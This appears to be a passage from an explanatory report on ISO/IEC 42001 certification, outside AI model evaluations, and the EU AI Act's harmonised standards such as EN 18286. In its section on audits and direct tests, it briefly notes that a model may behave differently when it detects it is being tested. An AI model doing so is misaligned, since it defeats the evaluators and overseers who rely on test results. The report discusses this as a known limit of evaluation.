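The ISO Survey, an annual count of valid certificates, should be the best source for the number of certificates. The 2024 edition did not list ISO/IEC 42001, as the table in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* shows. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the new edition covers the standard for the first time, with certificates valid on 31 December 2025. The survey counts only certificates from accredited certification bodies.

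Even these counts need careful interpretation, because the totals fluctuate with the number of certification bodies that send in data, as ISO has long warned. The number of ISO 9001 certificates in the survey rose 76%, from 837,978 in 2023 to 1,474,118 in 2024. A change in reporting is a more likely explanation than so many companies adopting a decades-old quality standard in one year.

A much less reliable figure comes from Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology company. In a press release on LiveNews.co.nz, *Among the Giants* (2026), it said it was one of fewer than 400 certified organizations worldwide in October 2026. It gave no source and had an interest in making the number sound small. But even if the true number were ten times higher, it would equal about 4% of the 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates at the end of 2024.

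More organizations are interested in ISO/IEC 42001 than are certified to it. In research published by BSI, which sells audits and training for the standard, 26% of organizations reported "taking steps" to align with it. Those steps could range from buying a copy of the standard to preparing for an audit.

Companies often seek certificates because large customers ask for them, which was an important reason ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 spread. There is little direct evidence of how strong that pressure is for ISO/IEC 42001. Aventra claims that its certificate lets clients "entirely bypass" vendor reviews that take months, which is what sellers hope for, but a sensible buyer would not skip the review entirely. A certificate can replace questions about whether a supplier has an AI policy or an internal audit, but not questions about how well its product works on the buyer's own data.

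### Cloud providers and AI developers

AWS describes itself as the first major cloud provider to announce accredited certification. Its announcement covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several developers; Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant; Amazon Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. In November 2025, according to Patil, AWS completed its first surveillance audit with no findings, meaning the auditors found no failure to meet the standard in what they examined. The services could still have made serious errors that year.

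Other large companies present their certification by product. Microsoft announced it for Microsoft 365 Copilot in March 2025, and Google lists its Gemini app and the Gemini features in Workspace as covered. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an American certification body with ANAB accreditation, had certified its AI management system.

A list of services does not show how much of the work behind them the auditors examined. Bedrock offers models that other companies trained, and an audit of AWS does not certify how those companies trained them. Customers of a company that trains its own models would need to read the scope and the Statement of Applicability to learn whether the certificate covers that training and any tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack.

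Even a scope that included both would leave a gap, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no pass marks and names no dangerous capability that every developer must test for. An auditor could object if a developer skipped a test it had promised, but would find it harder to object to a weak test that the developer had documented and approved.

### Does certification make AI safer?

The main criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is that a certificate proves that a company follows a process, while the public cares about what the company's AI does. The two screening firms are an example.

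*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) gives some evidence of what a review of documents can miss. The researchers rebuilt the model of a system that recognizes emotions in faces, made for an interactive art installation. They assessed it against a catalogue of detailed questions about an individual AI system, published by Fraunhofer, a German research organization. Their first assessment found too little data to check fairness across demographic groups. As they improved and tested the model, they found further problems, including inconsistent performance, that a review of documents alone could have missed. The improved model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, the two of its six dimensions that they examined. The study covered one small system, assessed by the people who improved it, and did not audit anyone against ISO/IEC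 42001. But an auditor who relied mainly on records could easily miss similar problems.

Older management standards, such as ISO 9001, have a longer track record. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching firms that adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that did not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business. Among the firms that survived, sales, employment and wages grew faster at the adopters. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but total injury costs did not. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot rule out that better-run companies were both more likely to seek certification and more likely to survive. The weak result on injuries matters for AI because a standard can accompany business success without doing much to reduce harms it was not designed to reduce.

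In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared facilities certified to the environmental management standard ISO 14001. Facilities that implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental performance after certification than those that implemented it poorly, though all of them could display the same certificate. This suggests that the standard can help when a company takes it seriously, but that outsiders cannot tell from the certificate whether it has.

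Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of outcomes under ISO/IEC 42001. The first certificates are only about two years old. Researchers would also need a measure of harm from AI that they could compare across companies, which is harder to find than data on sales or injury claims.

Defenders of the standard can fairly say that it was never meant to do what its critics ask. A product test covers one version on one day, whereas a management system should also catch later problems, as the screening firm's monthly check did. A company with no assigned responsibilities, incident records or process for correcting mistakes is unlikely to manage a dangerous AI system well. These are good reasons to require a management system, but weaker reasons to treat the certificate as evidence that a particular AI system is safe.

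### Audits and direct tests

Outside evaluators test AI models directly. METR, a nonprofit in California, gives models tasks in areas such as software engineering and compares their performance with the time that skilled people need. Its staff can discover abilities that a model's developer did not expect. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would instead ask how the developer looks for unexpected abilities, who receives the results and what happened after the last test.

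Direct tests also have weaknesses. A model may fail a task because the evaluator used poor tools or instructions, and it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A developer can also limit an evaluator's access or time. A test result does not show whether managers will delay a release because of it.

Audits and model evaluations would be more useful together. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can help a novice write dangerous malware. A later audit could check whether the finding reached the person responsible for the release, whether the developer added safeguards, and whether anyone tested them. ISO/IEC 42001 allows this arrangement but does not require a developer to hire an outside evaluator.

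### Standards for frontier AI

Peter Cihon made an early case for using international standards to govern advanced AI in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He argued that standards could spread good practices from leading laboratories to the rest of the world and help build trust between competing developers and states. ISO and IEC already had members and procedures in most large economies, while a new treaty body would start with neither. Market pressure and trade rules would give companies and governments reasons to adopt the standards. Cihon also warned that the standards then in development paid too little attention to the risks of advanced AI, and urged leading laboratories to help write them.

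The institutional part of his argument has held up fairly well. Accreditation bodies in India, Europe and the United States now assess certification bodies for the same AI standard, and large American companies have chosen to be audited against it. The content of the standards has changed less, and ISO/IEC 42001 applies to a frontier developer in the same way as to a company that sells recruitment software.

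Several researchers have proposed more specific rules. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, recommends that developers define acceptable risk in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. Developers would use those limits to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. They would base day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of risk are still unreliable. Anthony Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have written a risk management profile for general-purpose AI that adds to the guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 and its American counterpart. It includes advice on setting limits for unacceptable risk and on testing by independent teams.

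An international standard could turn proposals like these into requirements that an auditor can check. It could, for example, require a developer to set a capability threshold before training a model, give an outside evaluator enough access to test the model against it, and record what happened when the model crossed it. Experts would still have to agree on which capabilities to include and how to measure them. If SC 42 approved such a project in January 2027 and used the full 36 months, the text would reach the approval stage in January 2030. A Publicly Available Specification could be quicker, but it would only be temporary.

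## How the standards gain legal force, and where the EU went its own way

ISO/IEC 42001 is not legally binding on its own, but a law can give companies a legal benefit for following a standard. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, offers such a benefit to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Hiring tools like the two screening firms' generally fall into this group. But following ISO/IEC 42001 does not bring the benefit, because the European Commission found it unsuitable and asked for a different standard.

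### From request to presumption

Since 1985, EU product laws have set general requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act works the same way. It requires appropriate accuracy and effective human oversight, for example, and harmonised standards describe how to achieve them. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested to support an EU law. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described the route such a standard takes:

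1. **Request.** The Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards on particular legal requirements. It sent CEN and CENELEC its first AI request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in June 2025 with one that fits the adopted text.
2. **Drafting.** JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the standards. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in February 2026. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote.
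3. **Enquiry and approval.** National bodies comment and vote on the draft, and members of the public can comment too.
4. **Review.** Commission staff check the finished text against the Act. Their checklist asks for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, for reproducible tests, and for requirements on the product rather than on a company's competence or resources.
5. **Citation.** If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

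Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof. Without it, the screening firm would have to convince the national authority enforcing the Act that its own methods satisfy the law. If the firm follows a cited standard, the authority has to show that the firm's methods don't satisfy the law, as the European Commission explains in its guidance on AI standards. The firm may still use other methods. The presumption covers only the legal requirements listed in an annex to each standard, which matches the standard's clauses to the Act. If a national government or the European Parliament objects to a cited standard, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

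### Adoption without citation

Under agreements with ISO and IEC, CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard in full instead of writing their own. They add the letters EN to its number, as they did with ISO/IEC 23894 in 2024. Their members, the national bodies of 34 countries, must then give the text the status of a national standard without changing it.

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, labelled EN ISO/IEC 42001, gives it no legal force under the AI Act, because only citation in the Official Journal creates a presumption of conformity. A buyer could easily misread the EN label on a supplier's certificate as a sign of compliance with EU law. The buyer can check whether the standard has been cited by looking for its number in the Official Journal.

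### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, set out the main objections in its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The brief found that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organization using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. ISO and safety engineers differ over the meaning of risk in the same way.

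The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 only partly addresses this objection, because the organization still decides how to weigh harm to people against its commercial aims. A law on fundamental rights cannot leave that decision to the organization.

In the brief, the Joint Research Centre also objected that the international documents focus on organizations, whereas the Act regulates products. It wanted standards that cover each system from its first design to its use by customers and address its risks at every stage.

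The Joint Research Centre's remaining objection concerned how much the standards demand. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so it cannot support a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, but many are too open for this purpose. The Centre asked for explicit criteria that a provider must follow and an assessor can verify. A requirement that only tells the provider to decide what to monitor, how and when would not qualify.

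The brief was not an official position, but the Commission came to the same conclusion. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective of the management system, and ruled the standard unsuitable. It also states in its guidance on AI standards that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the Act.

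Because of this decision, a company that sells worldwide may need one management system for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and additional procedures for the EU. The EU normally prefers international standards for this reason, and World Trade Organization rules also encourage it to use them. Those rules allow exceptions where an international standard would not achieve a legitimate aim, and protecting fundamental rights could well qualify as such an aim.

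### What EN 18286 requires

The replacement is EN 18286, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. JTC 21 sent out a draft for comment in October 2025, and the final vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It was the first published standard written for the AI Act, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* notes.

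The October 2025 draft in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. According to a note in the draft, this differs from ISO 9001, where quality includes what customers expect. Four of the duties in Article 17 show how far the draft departs from ISO/IEC 42001.

| Duty | EN 18286 (draft) | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for complying with the law | Documented strategy for meeting each essential requirement of the Act | General commitment to meet applicable requirements |
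| Risk management | Risk is the probability and severity of harm, including interference with fundamental rights | Risk is the effect of uncertainty, and the organization sets its own criteria |
| Monitoring after sale | Compulsory part of the strategy | Control that the organization can exclude if it gives reasons |
| Serious incidents | Procedures to meet the Act's duty to report to the authorities | Control on telling users about incidents |

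The last of these duties would have changed how the screening firm responded when its monthly check found a ratio of 0.75 at one employer. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the firm corrected the fault and kept a record. Under the Act, a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the gap amounted to unlawful discrimination, the firm would also have to report it to the national authority, usually within 15 days of learning about it.

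Much of the firm's earlier work would still be useful. An annex matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and the Joint Research Centre thought some clauses of the ISO standard were worth reusing. Internal audits, staff training records and the correction process could serve both systems.

EN 18286 leaves most of the technical questions open. It requires a provider to have a strategy for accuracy, data quality and human oversight, but the detailed methods belong in other standards. For each requirement, the draft lets the provider choose a cited harmonised standard, a specification adopted by the Commission, another standard, or a solution of its own. EN 18286 does not give a correct figure for the second screening firm's limit, and the firm would have to defend its choice of 0.65 in terms of harm to applicants.

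General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are also outside the Commission's request. Their providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity. A hiring tool built on such a model still has to meet the high-risk requirements, but EN 18286 does not specify which dangerous capabilities the model's developer should test for.

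### The missing standards and the new dates

The Commission requested standards on ten subjects, one of which is quality management. JTC 21's main drafts on the other nine appear below, each with a question that the Joint Research Centre wanted it to address. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject and article of the Act | Draft | Question to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (9) | prEN 18228 | How does a provider show by testing that its safeguards work? |
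| Data quality and bias (10) | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 | How should it choose and justify measures of data quality? |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (12–14) | prEN 18229-1 | Which events must a system record, and how can a provider test that oversight prevents harm? |
| Accuracy and robustness (15) | prEN 18229-2 | Why are the chosen measures and thresholds appropriate? |
| Cybersecurity (15) | prEN 18282 | How should it test for attacks such as poisoned training data? |
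| Conformity assessment (43) | prEN 18285 | What must an assessor check and know? |

The gap on risk management is the most awkward, because EN 18286 relies on the risk management standard, prEN 18228, for several of its definitions. prEN 18228 was only a working draft when JTC 21 circulated EN 18286 for comment, and iTeh's 2026 page still describes it as under development.

Even the finished set of standards will contain few fixed figures. The Joint Research Centre accepted that no standard could prescribe an accuracy threshold for every high-risk system, so it asked for rules that require providers to show why their thresholds are suitable. This is less ambitious than setting a fixed threshold, but it goes well beyond ISO/IEC 42001.

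The work has run late. The Joint Research Centre wrote in 2024 that the committees were struggling to agree even on which projects to start. In February 2025 about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. A year later, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" as a substitute, but the Commission had no plans to do so and was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

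Lawmakers moved the deadlines instead. Most high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the Official Journal published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) only nine days earlier.

- High-risk systems in the areas listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months.
- High-risk AI inside products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, has until 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

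These dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. If the risk management standard arrived in autumn 2027, the screening firm would have only weeks to adapt. Companies had a reasonable case for more time, since they could not follow standards that did not exist. But job applicants also wait 16 months longer for protections such as compulsory human oversight. Until then, they must rely mainly on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws.

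### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

Private organizations write harmonised standards and sell them under copyright, yet the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*, that these standards form part of EU law. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused, citing copyright. The groups sued, and on 5 March 2024 the court, building on its 2016 ruling, found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because people must be able to read the law.

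The Commission now accepts that it must disclose a harmonised standard once the Official Journal has cited it. By that reasoning, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since October 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 has not been cited there, so the ruling gives the public no similar right to read it.

After the 2024 judgment on finished standards, the next dispute was about how organizations write them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the public could not check who was involved. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

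The group had put similar questions to the Commission before. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) said that transparency was already a key principle of standard-setting and part of the code of conduct that all participants must respect. But the same code bars participants from revealing other participants' identities or employers without consent. JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

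In its longer reply of February 2026, the Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts or minutes, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also argued that the work needs technical experts from industry and that other interests are well represented. In a survey of JTC 21's working groups, more than half the experts came from civil society, public authorities and universities or described themselves as independent. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group for the quality management standard. The consumer body ANEC helped draft EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

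These facts are evidence against the claim that large companies control the committee, but they do not settle the question. Outsiders cannot check the survey without knowing whom the experts work for, and an "independent" expert could be a consultant with industry clients. The Commission also acknowledged that civil society groups still find it hard to take part because the process is long and expensive, although the EU gives ANEC alone an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards.

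The argument about commercial interests is stronger for drafts than for names. CEN and CENELEC sell the text of standards, so free drafts could reduce their sales, but they couldn't sell a list of experts' employers. The legal argument also has a practical weakness, because a standard becomes part of EU law on the day it is cited, after JTC 21 has already settled what it requires.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote to the Commission on 30 April 2026 that the court had not decided whether the public interest also extended to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

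The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November did not go as far as the complainants wanted. Her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that transparency matters in drafting any measure that will play a key role in EU law, and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more of it. Her office publicized her suggestions two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

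The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on suggestions. A change in the law could have more effect. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 rules on European standardisation. The European Parliament and national governments could use the new regulation to require the disclosure of experts' affiliations.

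### Lighter recognition in Colorado and Australia

Other governments have referred to ISO/IEC 42001 directly instead of commissioning their own standard. Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, required companies that use high-risk AI to run a risk management programme. The law named ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as benchmarks for judging whether a programme was reasonable.

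The Colorado law also gave a company accused of a violation a defence if it had found and fixed the problem through testing, user feedback or internal review, and otherwise complied with ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework or an equivalent. The company had to prove all this, whereas in the EU a presumption of conformity leaves the authority to prove that a system does not conform. A certificate could have helped as evidence of compliance, but it would not have shown that the company had fixed the problem.

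No company used this defence. Colorado postponed the law from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the compulsory risk management programme and the defence based on ISO/IEC 42001.

Australia has used the standard only as a source of advice. Its Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 set out ten "guardrails" that drew on ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. In October 2025 the government's National AI Centre published its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which condensed them into six practices, including deciding who is accountable, testing and monitoring systems, and maintaining human control. A company that follows the guidance gets no presumption of conformity and no statutory defence. It might persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care, but only under the general law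 and with evidence about its own system.
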